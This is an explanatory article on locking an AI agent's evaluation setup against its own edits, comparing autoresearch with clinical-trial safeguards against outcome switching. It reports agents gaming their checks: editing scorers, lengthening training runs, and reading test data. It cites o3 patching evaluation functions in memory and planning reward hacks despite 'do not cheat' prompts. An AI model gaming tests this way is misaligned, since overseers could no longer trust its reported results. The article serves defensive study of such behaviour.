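# Which parts of an autonomous agent's evaluation setup must be locked against its own edits

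## What is an agent's evaluation setup, and why compare it to a clinical trial?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps using tools. It edits files, runs programs, reads the output and chooses its next step. Companies and researchers use agents to repair software, analyse data and run machine-learning experiments, often for hours without a person watching. Reading everything an agent did in that time is slow, so people usually evaluate the work with a program that runs tests or computes a score.

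An agent's evaluation setup is everything that determines the verdict on its work. It includes the brief, which is the written instructions that state the task and its limits. The harness is the code that runs the work, applies the tests and produces the score, and the scorer is the part of the harness that turns results into a score or a pass. The setup also includes the data, the records and the success criteria, which are the metric, threshold, comparison and stopping rule that decide whether the work counts as a success. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, likewise count the task specification, the tools and the starting state of the file system among the inputs to an agent's evaluation. They also point out that a setup can be unfair to the agent, for example when the brief omits a file path that the grading code expects and the agent has to guess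 it.

An agent often works in the same folder as its own tests, scoring code and instructions. Tampering is any edit to these files that changes the verdict without changing the quality of the work, whatever the agent's intent. It is one kind of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. A lock is any measure that stops the agent from changing a part of the setup (a write lock) or seeing it (a read lock). Designers have to decide which parts to lock, how to detect edits to them, and how to correct rules that turn out to be wrong. Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, because the people who run a clinical trial often have a stake in its result.

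### Autoresearch and its three files

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a small open-source project that contains nearly all of these parts. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes the idea as giving an agent a small but real setup for training a language model and letting it experiment overnight. Three files matter:

- `train.py` contains the model, the training loop and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model as it learns. The agent edits this file and may change anything in it.
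- `prepare.py` contains fixed constants, the code that prepares and loads the data, and the scoring function. The agent must not edit it.
- `program.md` is the brief, in plain English. The human writes and revises it.

Each experiment trains a model for five minutes. The score is validation bits per byte, or `val_bpb`, computed on text set aside for testing. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the better it predicts the text, the fewer bits it would need to encode it. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a reader's notes on the code, sets out the calculation:

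bits per byte = (sum of −ln p over all tokens) ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural-log units into bits. Dividing by bytes keeps the number comparable between models that split text into tokens of different lengths. Lower values are better. The time limit also keeps runs comparable, since the agent may change the model's size and therefore its training speed. However, Karpathy notes that the limit makes results from different machines impossible to compare.

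The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), a user's walk-through of the code as of March 28, describes the loop. The agent changes `train.py` to try one idea and saves the change in Git, a program that keeps a history of file versions. It runs the script, sends the output to a text file and looks up the score, `val_bpb`, there. It logs the score, a short description and the status "keep", "discard" or "crash" in `results.tsv`. The agent keeps the change if the score fell and otherwise restores the previous version. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

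In the general vocabulary, `program.md` is the brief, `prepare.py` is most of the harness, and its function `evaluate_bpb` is the scorer. The success criterion is a lower `val_bpb` than the best so far, after five minutes of training. Held-out data are test cases or answers kept from the agent while it works. The validation text fits that description only in a loose sense, because the training code is not supposed to learn from it but nothing hides it from the agent.

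### A boundary made of words

People who write about autoresearch tend to call `prepare.py` frozen or read-only. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which applies the same loop to recordings of Quran recitation, calls it "a frozen evaluation file". In the repository, only the words "do not modify" and matching rules in the brief protect the file. According to the reader's notes in *karpathy/autoresearch*, nothing technical stops the agent from removing the time limit or altering the evaluation function. Karpathy even advises users to start their coding agent with "all permissions" disabled, presumably meaning the prompts that ask a person to approve each action.

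The notes' author concludes that the written instructions are enough, at least for this setup and with Anthropic's model Claude, though this is one person's impression. *The Safeguards Have to Run*, a first-hand account of an automated research program, argues instead that a plain-language instruction can describe a safeguard but cannot enforce it.

Some evidence for the sceptical view comes from economics. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, adapted autoresearch to a forecasting problem and ran three searches totalling 661 experiments. The brief asked the agent to find a good way of tuning one particular forecasting method and told it not to combine that method with others. As easy gains ran out, all three searches drifted from the task. One ended with a different method, a ranking of forecasters plus a correction for recent errors. The brief was partly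 responsible, since it also encouraged "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas. But the score rewarded the drift, and nothing comparable enforced the instruction against it.

Enforcing read-only access to `prepare.py` would protect the evaluation only partly, because two of the most important rules take effect in `train.py`, which the agent is allowed to edit. The scoring function is in `prepare.py`, but `train.py` calls it and prints the result, and the loop takes the score from that printout. The time limit is also a constant in `prepare.py`, but the check that ends training after 300 seconds runs in `train.py`.

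Later systems have moved these steps out of the agent's file. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an external evaluator measures every run, so an agent gains nothing by printing a better score or a false runtime. In *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026), a separate wrapper program launches the training and enforces the time limit. Shin reversed the order of the call, so the evaluator starts the agent's script, receives its forecasts and computes the error itself.

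### Three ways to a lower number

Suppose the log shows that `val_bpb` fell overnight. At least three different things may have happened.

Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy applied the same 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This second result is the main evidence that the model got better, because we would have no reason to expect a gain that existed only in the small model's scoring to shorten a larger model's training time.

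If an agent edits the scorer by removing the division by ln 2 from `evaluate_bpb`, a model that scored 1.00 now scores 0.69, even though the model hasn't changed. The edit could even be an honest mistake made while tidying the code.

An agent can also change the criterion itself. If it deletes the check that ends training after 300 seconds, the model trains for ten minutes and the number falls. The scorer measures the model correctly, but the experiment was meant to find which training recipe learns best in five minutes, and the logged result no longer measures that.

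All three leave the same line in the log, a lower score with the status "keep". Kahn also mentions Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, who reported a 19% gain after 37 overnight experiments on company data. There is no reason to doubt the figure, but a reader cannot tell from it alone which of the three produced it. Handing the checking to another agent is not a simple solution either. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this ability, called HackBench, and reports that current research agents do not locate reward hacks well enough.

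### Editing a part and reading it

An agent can also spoil a measurement by reading something, which a write lock does not prevent. In autoresearch, the validation text is an ordinary file on the same machine. If the agent changed `train.py` to train the model on this file, the score would fall sharply even though `prepare.py` was untouched.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with shortcuts planted in them, deliberately separates write access from read access. The agent cannot edit the evaluator, but it can open the public test set, which includes the correct answers. Only an instruction restricts it to using those answers through the evaluator.

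Reading is not always harmful. The brief in autoresearch tells the agent to read `prepare.py` before it starts, and the agent could hardly write a working training script otherwise. The risk is that the agent can see the answers or learn about them from its scores. The second is harder to prevent, since every experiment reveals a little about the test data. After a few hundred attempts, the best score is partly due to luck, even if the agent never opened a forbidden file.

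Shin measured this effect by giving the agent euro area growth figures only up to 2016 during the searches. After the searches ended, Shin added the figures for 2017 to 2025 and scored each final method on them once. Forecast errors are reported relative to a simple average of the forecasters, so a value below 1 is an improvement. One method went from 0.510 on the search data to 0.811 on the new data, another from 0.858 to 0.945, and the third from 0.808 to 1.089, which is worse than the simple average. Because there are only 36 new quarters, Shin treats the significance tests as descriptive. The model may also have learned facts about those years in its original training, which locking the folder cannot prevent.

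### What a clinical trial fixes in advance

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. In the most common design for testing whether a treatment works, investigators randomly assign participants to the new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo, and then compare the groups. In a trial of a new drug for high blood pressure, for example, the investigators write a **protocol** before the first participant joins. It states who may take part, what each group receives, and what the staff will measure and when. An ethics committee has to approve it.

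The protocol names a **primary outcome**, the measure on which the main conclusion rests. Here it might be the change in systolic blood pressure after twelve weeks. The investigators also use this outcome to calculate how many participants they need. A **statistical analysis plan** sets out in more detail which participants count, how to treat missing readings, and which test to apply. Statisticians should complete the plan before they learn who received the drug.

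The sponsor, usually the company or university responsible for the trial, enters the trial's main features in a public **registry** such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The registry keeps earlier versions of each entry so that outsiders can compare the plan with the published report. **Blinding** means that participants, doctors or analysts do not know who received which treatment, so they cannot adjust their behaviour or readings to it. Someone must still watch for harm during the trial. In larger or riskier trials, a small **data monitoring committee** independent of the sponsor does this. It sees the results for each treatment group and can recommend stopping the trial early.

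| In a clinical trial | Counterpart in an agent's setup | In autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Brief and harness | `program.md` and `prepare.py` |
| Primary outcome | Metric named in the success criteria | `val_bpb` after five minutes of training |
| Statistical analysis plan | Scorer and rule of comparison | `evaluate_bpb`; keep the change if the score falls |
| Registry | Dated copy of the rules outside the agent's reach | Public repository, for the original files only |
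| Blinding | Read lock on held-out data and on results | None; the agent sees every score |
| Data monitoring committee | Independent person or program that can halt the run | None; the brief tells the agent never to ask for human input |

The comparison is useful because in both fields, whoever wants a good result can often change the rules that define one. A drug company may design the trial, pay for it, hold the data and employ the statisticians. If the trial finds no difference in blood pressure but does find one in headaches, the company can make headaches the main outcome in its report. Researchers call this outcome switching when the report doesn't disclose the change. Similarly, an agent told to lower a score may be able to edit the code that computes it. Neither case requires dishonesty. An investigator who has seen the data can sincerely come to believe that headaches were the better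 measure all along, and a loop that keeps every change that lowers the score will keep those that do so through a scoring bug along with real improvements.

Sometimes the agent writes the evaluation itself. Li and colleagues had an agent create tests for other agents, including the tasks, the grading criteria and a reference solution. The agent was supposed to make tests that the other agents would find hard, and the easiest way to do that is to write a test nobody can pass. The researchers therefore accepted a test only if the agent's own reference solution scored at least 0.9 on it. They also ran the tests on additional models and hid those results from the agent, which is close to blinding in a clinical trial.

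Some researchers already borrow directly from trials and neighbouring fields. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that scientists who run behavioural experiments on AI agents should publish their plans beforehand, as many do for experiments on people. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents manage a year of experiments they cannot undo, uses a stricter method. Its creators recorded a hash of each of 167 files, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the run could start only if every hash matched. They locked the analysis code before any formal score existed. The lock did not cover the preregistration documents, which they hashed only afterwards.

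The comparison has limits. A large drug trial usually tests one treatment once, whereas autoresearch scores a hundred candidates a night on the same text and keeps the winners. In medicine, this would count as exploration and would still need a confirming test on fresh data. But researchers can check a suspicious figure by repeating a five-minute training run, which nobody can do with a five-year trial. Shin saved every candidate script so that others could recompute a line of the log instead of trusting it, although the public archive contains only the logs and the final code.

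## How does medicine detect and prevent changes made during a trial?

Outcome switching is hard to see in a published paper. If the company in the blood pressure example makes headaches its main outcome, the headache figures are still genuine and the statistical test is standard. A reader can discover the change only by comparing the paper with a plan the investigators wrote before they had results. Researchers have made this comparison for thousands of trials and found that each of medicine's safeguards catches some changes and misses others.

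### Why switching misleads

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a useless treatment would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of passing on a single outcome fixed in advance. If the investigators measure k outcomes, and the outcomes are independent of one another, the chance that the drug fails on every one is 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false success is therefore:

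1 − 0.95^k

The risk of at least one false positive is 23% for 5 outcomes, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. A reader who sees all 20 results can discount one success among 19 failures, but a reader who sees only the success, presented as the planned main outcome, will assume the risk was 5% rather than 64%.

The formula can overstate the chance of a false success. Outcomes in a real trial usually overlap, as blood pressure at eight weeks and at twelve weeks would, and this lowers the chance. Many trials also use two-sided tests, in which half of the 5% consists of results that make the drug look harmful. If only results in the drug's favour count as successes, the figures are 22% for 10 outcomes and 40% for 20. These are still far above 5%, and trials often measure more than 20 outcomes.

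Switching outcomes also distorts the results of drugs that do work. If a drug has a small effect and the investigators report whichever outcome happened to show the largest effect, doctors will expect too much of the drug.

### What the original plans revealed

Before public registries were common, outsiders could not easily see a trial's plan. Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials*, therefore used protocols that the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. They compared the protocols of 102 trials with the 122 journal articles that followed. In 62% of the trials, the investigators had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. Statistically significant results were also more likely to be reported in full, with odds 2.4 times as high for outcomes that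 measured a treatment's benefits.

The team also asked the investigators whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who responded, 42 said no, although the documents showed otherwise. They may have forgotten, misunderstood the question or preferred not to say, but their answers show that asking investigators is a poor substitute for checking the plan.

A similar comparison in Canada covered 48 trials that the national health research agency had funded after a demanding peer review. Primary outcomes differed between protocol and publication in 19 of them (40%). The changes favoured statistically significant results in 9 of the 19 and non-significant ones in 4, and were mixed or unclear in the rest, so a wish for significant results does not explain all of them. When asked why they had not reported some measures of benefit, investigators most often said that the measures lacked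 clinical importance. Investigators in 13 trials said that the results had not been significant, and omitting results for that reason biases the published record.

Later work has found somewhat lower rates. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles that had checked primary outcomes in 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimates that between 29% and 37% of studies have a primary outcome that differs from the plan. Results vary widely between articles, and a new one could plausibly report anything from 10% to 68%. Many articles did not record whether the investigators had disclosed the change, so the pooled figure doesn't separate hidden changes from disclosed ones. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review from November 2026, cites a lower figure for cancer research, where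 39 of 216 trials (18%) had switched outcomes.

### Reporting rules and the COMPare project

Investigators sometimes have good reasons to amend a protocol, so medicine's reporting rules allow changes to outcomes but require disclosure. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a trial's protocol should contain, and a companion guideline, CONSORT 2025, covers the published report. Under its item on protocol changes, reproduced in the EQUATOR Network's *Changes to trial protocol*, authors should report important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give the reason. According to the same page, none of the reports from the Danish and Canadian trials, 150 in all, had mentioned a change from the protocol.

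Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT. To test what that endorsement means in practice, an Oxford-based group (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. (The project's website, COMPare's *Tracking switched outcomes in clinical trials*, gives the period as October 2015 to January 2016.) For each trial, the team used the protocol from before the trial began or, if they could not find one, the registry entry from that time. Two researchers extracted the outcomes, and a senior colleague then repeated the work. If a paper openly declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

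Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that the authors did not identify as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The team sent the journals a short correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
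|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The total of 58 makes the problem look worse than it was, because one missing secondary outcome among a dozen was enough to require a letter. Thirteen trials left out a planned primary outcome altogether, which is a more serious failure. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which rejected every letter, had the best record on primary outcomes. The team also judged its own criticisms, although it published its coding sheets so that anyone could dispute them. It knows of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it identified.

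The editors' replies show why the rules had so little effect. Editors at *Annals* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They can, but CONSORT allows authors to change outcomes as long as they declare the changes. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, yet the average paper reported several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and registry. Goldacre and colleagues had found that this took one to seven hours per trial.

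Researchers have also tried to get peer reviewers to check for discrepancies between manuscripts and registrations. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, one trial sent reviewers information about each study's registration and found no reduction in discrepancies. *Discrepancy review* tested the feasibility of assigning one reviewer to compare the manuscript with the registration. This may work better because it makes one person responsible for the comparison, but a feasibility study cannot establish how many discrepancies it would prevent.

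### Registries and their old versions

Several editors dismissed registry entries as vague or out of date. Their criticism had some merit, since the COMPare team itself found one trial whose planned outcomes differed between two registries and a protocol from the same period, giving three versions in all. But for most trials the registry is the only public record of the plan, so detecting changes depends heavily on accurate entries.

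The trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required investigators to register a trial before enrolling the first participant, and thousands of journals say they follow this policy. A sponsor can update its entry at any time but cannot erase the old plan, because the registry keeps the dated earlier versions.

This protection fails if the first version is registered too late. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined five psychiatry journals that required registration in advance. Of the 181 trials subject to this rule, 21 were not registered and 61 were registered after they began, 30 of them at least a year after. An investigator who registers that late may already know some of the results and can list the outcome that worked as the planned one.

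Readers who check only the latest version of a registry entry can also miss a changed outcome. Suppose the sponsor of the blood pressure trial registers the right outcome on time, sees the results, changes the registry entry to headaches, and then publishes a paper about headaches. The paper matches the current entry, so a reader has to compare the versions in the entry's history to find the switch.

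Researchers in Germany downloaded every registry version for 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres had completed between 2009 and 2017. In 23% of the trials, the primary outcome in the registry changed after the trial began. Most of these changes only added or removed detail, but in 8% of trials the sponsor added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome. Sponsors made these major changes between completion and publication in 49 trials, and after publication in 36.

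The researchers also read the papers for a random sample of 292 trials. In 41% of these trials, the published primary outcome differed from the latest registry entry. In another 14%, the paper matched the latest entry, but the entry had changed since the trial began, so the difference was visible only in the old versions. About a third of these hidden changes were major. Altogether, 161 of the 292 trials had a change, and only two of the papers mentioned it.

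Because 48 of the papers did not explicitly identify a primary outcome, the researchers had to infer it from the sample size calculation or the order of the results. Changes within the registry were more common in trials with an industry sponsor (47%) than in others (14%). Companies may switch outcomes more often, or they may be more careful to keep their entries up to date.

### Outcomes too vague to be switched visibly

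A version history can reveal a switched outcome only if someone changes the text. If the original wording is vague enough, investigators can choose among several outcomes without editing it.

*Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching* (Kahan and Jairath, 2018) demonstrated this with data from the TRIGGER trial, which compared two transfusion policies for 936 patients with bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. Doctors gave blood when a patient's haemoglobin fell below 10 grams per decilitre under the liberal policy, and below 8 under the restrictive one. The main clinical outcome was "further bleeding".

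But the bleeding outcome can be defined in several ways. It could include persistent bleeding, which continues after the patient's first examination, or only recurrent bleeding, which stops and starts again. Doctors could have to confirm it by looking inside the gut, or they could also rely on signs such as vomiting blood. They could count bleeding only during the hospital stay or up to day 28. These three choices give eight definitions, and Kahan and Jairath analysed the same patients under all of them. The table gives the odds ratio for each definition, with the p-value in brackets. A ratio below 1 means less bleeding under the restrictive policy, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

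| What counts as further bleeding | In hospital | Up to day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent or recurrent, by direct view or clinical judgement | 0.94 (0.89) | 0.83 (0.47) |
| Recurrent only, by direct view or clinical judgement | 0.46 (0.04) | 0.58 (0.007) |
| Persistent or recurrent, by direct view only | 0.54 (0.18) | 0.50 (0.002) |
| Recurrent only, by direct view only | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.39 (0.006) |

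Five of the eight results are significant. Depending on the definition, the restrictive policy seems to make almost no difference or to cut the odds of bleeding by as much as three quarters. TRIGGER's investigators had specified their definition as persistent or recurrent bleeding, directly observed, up to day 28, which gives an odds ratio of 0.50. If they had registered only "further bleeding", they could have published any of the eight results and still matched their registry entry.

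This is only one trial, and its most dramatic result rests on 3 bleeds in one group and 14 in the other, so other trials may be less sensitive to the wording. But vague registration is very common. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) examined 538 outcomes that sponsors had registered before their trials began. They checked whether each entry specified the measurement, the value taken for each participant, any cutoff, and whether the analysis would treat the result as a number or a category. For blood pressure, the entry would need to state whether the investigators will compare each person's reading at twelve weeks or the change since the start, and whether they will report an average or the share of people below a certain level.

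Only 13% of the outcomes met this standard. The share was 75% in the latest version of the entries, which included the results, so sponsors had mostly supplied the missing details later. The standard is strict, and the item most often missing was whether the result was a number or a category. Still, each missing detail leaves a choice that investigators can make after seeing the data.

To remove the ambiguity, Kahan and Jairath suggest that investigators publish in advance the code that will calculate the outcome from the trial's database. This would make a protocol more like autoresearch, where the scoring function is already code and "lower `val_bpb`" has an exact meaning. An agent can still change an exact metric if it can edit the file that contains it, whereas a trial's outcome is often open to interpretation but hard to change secretly.

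### Analysis plans and blinding

Even when an outcome is precisely defined, investigators can still choose how to analyze it. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* gives the example of investigators who plan an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all participants in the group they were assigned to, but report a per-protocol analysis, which counts only those who followed the treatment as instructed. In the blood pressure trial, a per-protocol analysis would leave out people who stopped taking the drug because it didn't seem to help, making the drug look better than it is.

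The statistical analysis plan, which the statisticians sign before the blinding ends, is meant to settle such questions. A signed plan guides the trial team, but it protects readers only if they can see it. In one study summarised in *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*, the analysis of the primary outcome differed between protocol and paper, without acknowledgement, in 25 of 42 trials. Subgroup analyses, which look for effects in particular kinds of patients, differed in all 25 trials where the comparison was possible.

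Readers usually get the analysis plan too late for it to prevent changes during the trial. Ying and colleagues note that sponsors rarely publish plans before a trial begins and mostly upload them with the results. An outsider then has to trust the date on the document, whereas a registry entry gets its date from an organisation with no stake in the trial.

Unlike the other safeguards, blinding leaves investigators free to change the rules but hides the results they would need to change them in the drug's favour. The EQUATOR Network reproduces an example from a heart trial whose primary outcome was death from any cause. Without knowing the results for each group, the monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected and that the trial would be too small to give an answer. The steering committee then added a second primary outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions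 for heart disease. Since the decision rested on the overall death rate, the committee could not have been picking an outcome on which the treatment was winning.

However, many trials can't be fully blinded. Surgeons know which operation they performed, and the doctors in TRIGGER knew which transfusion policy their hospital followed. Investigators in such trials can still keep each group's combined results from the people who set the rules, but those people may form a strong impression from the patients they see. Timing also matters, because a change to an outcome that would be harmless the day before unblinding can be seriously misleading the day after, so CONSORT 2025 asks authors to report when they made a change as well as what they changed.

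### Did registration change the results?

If investigators used to pick favourable outcomes and registration stopped them, successful trials should have become rarer. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found such a drop in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

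None of the earlier trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones had. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If their investigators had been able to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials might have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate. Testing multiple outcomes would produce a similar rate by chance even if the treatments did nothing.

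Registration arrived for all of these trials at once, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some alternatives. Investigators compared drugs with placebos about as often in both periods (60% and 64% of trials), so the later drugs did not face tougher competitors. But Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that companies may have had fewer effective new heart drugs to test, an explanation that is harder to dismiss.

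The type of outcome changed too. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as artery width, blood pressure or weight, which are easier to improve than survival. Nearly all of the later trials counted deaths or events such as heart attacks. This change cannot fully explain the drop in successes, because among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list that measured deaths or clinical events, the success rate still fell from about 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

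A fairer test would compare registered and unregistered trials of the same treatment from the same years. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) came close. It covered 322 trials from 67 meta-analyses, each on a single medical question, and compared effects within each meta-analysis. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits. Their odds ratios were on average 0.81 times those of trials registered in advance, where a figure below 1 means a larger apparent benefit. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so the difference was not quite statistically significant.

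Earlier comparisons had disagreed. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) examined trials of new cancer drugs and, according to Dechartres and colleagues, found that registered and unregistered trials were equally likely to favour the drug. A later study of heart trials found fewer positive results among the registered ones. Careful investigators may also be more likely to register on time and to run a sound trial in other ways. The evidence therefore fits a modest effect of registration, much smaller than the fall from 57% to 8% suggests. A large effect would be surprising anyway, because many investigators still switch outcomes after registering them.

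### Automated checks

The COMPare team needed up to seven hours to check one trial, which is one reason journals don't do it routinely. Language models have made parts of the job much less laborious. Ying and colleagues built a system that downloads the last registry version from before a trial started and the most recent version. It matches the outcomes in the two versions and compares them element by element. They validated it on 150 trials with 2,292 outcomes. The system caught 97% of the outcomes that had changed, and 95% of those it flagged had changed. It also identified 96% of the outcomes that had disappeared and 98% of the new ones.

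The cost per trial ranged from $0.13 to $1.80, depending on the model. GPT-4o took about a minute and a half per trial, while a person needed about 27 minutes just to review its answers. The models used are now several generations old, so a current version would probably do better. The accuracy figures may be slightly too high because the human raters could see one model's answers while they formed their own judgements.

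The system compares versions of a registry entry. It was not tested on journal articles, where the description of an outcome may be scattered across the methods, tables and figures. It would therefore catch a sponsor who changes the registry entry to match the paper, but not one who leaves the entry unchanged and reports a different outcome in the paper.

*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested whether small, freely available models could tell if an outcome planned for a trial matched one reported in its paper. Judging a match can require medical knowledge. "Glycaemic control" is an acceptable description of a planned measurement of HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar, but "pain" does not cover a planned outcome of "pain severity and knee range of motion".

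The best combination of three models was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right for about 79%, because that share of the pairs did not match. Older models trained specifically for this task had done better, though on a somewhat easier set of pairs. The results also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told the models not to accept partly reported outcomes, one recognised only a third of the true matches. About one in ten of the models' written explanations contained invented material.

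Neither system can determine whether a change was justified, because that depends on when the investigators made it and what they knew at the time, and the registry text often omits both. For now, Ying and colleagues recommend using their system to flag changes for editors and regulators to review individually.

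## How often do agents alter their own tests, and how much does locking help?

Researchers can measure the effect of a lock by having agents repeat the same task hundreds of times with and without it. Locks work well against the specific edits they are built to stop. Estimates of how often agents attempt such edits vary far more than estimates of how well locks work, partly because researchers count different things.

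### Three tasks under four sets of locks

The most direct test is *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), which gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk from a table of data, recognising objects in small images, and classifying sentences as positive or negative. Each task came as a folder with a training script, an evaluation script and a reference version of the metric. As in autoresearch, the agent was supposed to improve the model but could propose edits to any file in the folder.

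Every episode started from a fresh copy of the folder. A program applied the agent's edits, trained and scored the model, and logged which files the scripts opened. Atinafu and Cohen looked for two kinds of cheating. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes how the score is computed or reported. In leakage, the training script reads the test data or the answers.

They ran the tasks under four regimes: no locks, a lock on the scorer, a lock on the test data, and both locks. Under the scorer lock, the agent can still edit the evaluation script, but the edit has no effect because the program computes the score with a clean copy stored outside the folder. The data lock blocks the training script from opening any test file.

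Two kinds of agent then worked under each regime. One followed a script that attempted both kinds of cheating, to find out what was possible. The other had only a prompt asking it to improve the metric. The table gives the share of episodes in which cheating succeeded.

| Regime | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Unscripted tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
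| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data closed | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both locks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted results follow almost directly from the design, because if the clean copy always supplies the score, no edit to the other copy can change it. The results also confirm that the locks worked as intended and that both were needed. With only one lock in place, the scripted attack still succeeded in all 120 episodes for each of the two language models.

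The unscripted results are more informative because nobody told these agents to cheat. They edited the scorer in about half of the episodes but never opened the test data during training. When they could edit the scorer, their reported scores were often well above their true scores.

The figure of one half needs some caution because it combines two designs of unscripted agent that Atinafu and Cohen don't report separately. If one design always edited the scorer and the other never did, the rate would be exactly 50% for both language models, as it was. Any edit to the evaluation script also counted as an attempt, even a clumsy one.

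The experiment also used two very weak models from 2024, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a version of Qwen1.5 with 7 billion. Models that small may rewrite an evaluation script because they have misunderstood the task. The experiment therefore shows that an unlocked scorer is easy to corrupt and that locking it fixes this, but the 50% figure is not a usable estimate for current agents.

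Locking the scorer raised the median runtime of the unscripted agents by 25 to 31%. For a control agent that edited nothing, both locks together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to the extra rounds of evaluation and checking that active agents trigger. With the same slowdown, autoresearch would complete 76 to 80 experiments a night instead of 100. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since training takes up nearly all of each experiment's runtime.

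Atinafu and Cohen did not test attempts to break out of the folder through the operating system. Their file log can also miss a read if the training script starts a second program to read the file. More capable agents are more likely to find such routes.

### What stronger models did with an open scorer

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. The report is now mainly of historical interest, but it describes in detail how OpenAI's o3 model manipulated its scores when METR tested it on programming and AI research tasks. On one task, o3's code replaced the evaluation function with one that always returned a perfect score. On another, it redefined the test for equality so that every answer counted as identical to the correct one.

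In both cases o3's code made the change in memory while the scorer was running, and the scoring file stayed the same, so a write lock on that file would not have stopped either one. Atinafu and Cohen's approach of computing the score from a clean copy would help only if the agent's code could not run inside the same program as the scorer.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could read the whole scoring function. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

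METR also tested whether instructions could do the work of a lock. It added various sentences to the prompt for one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
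| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

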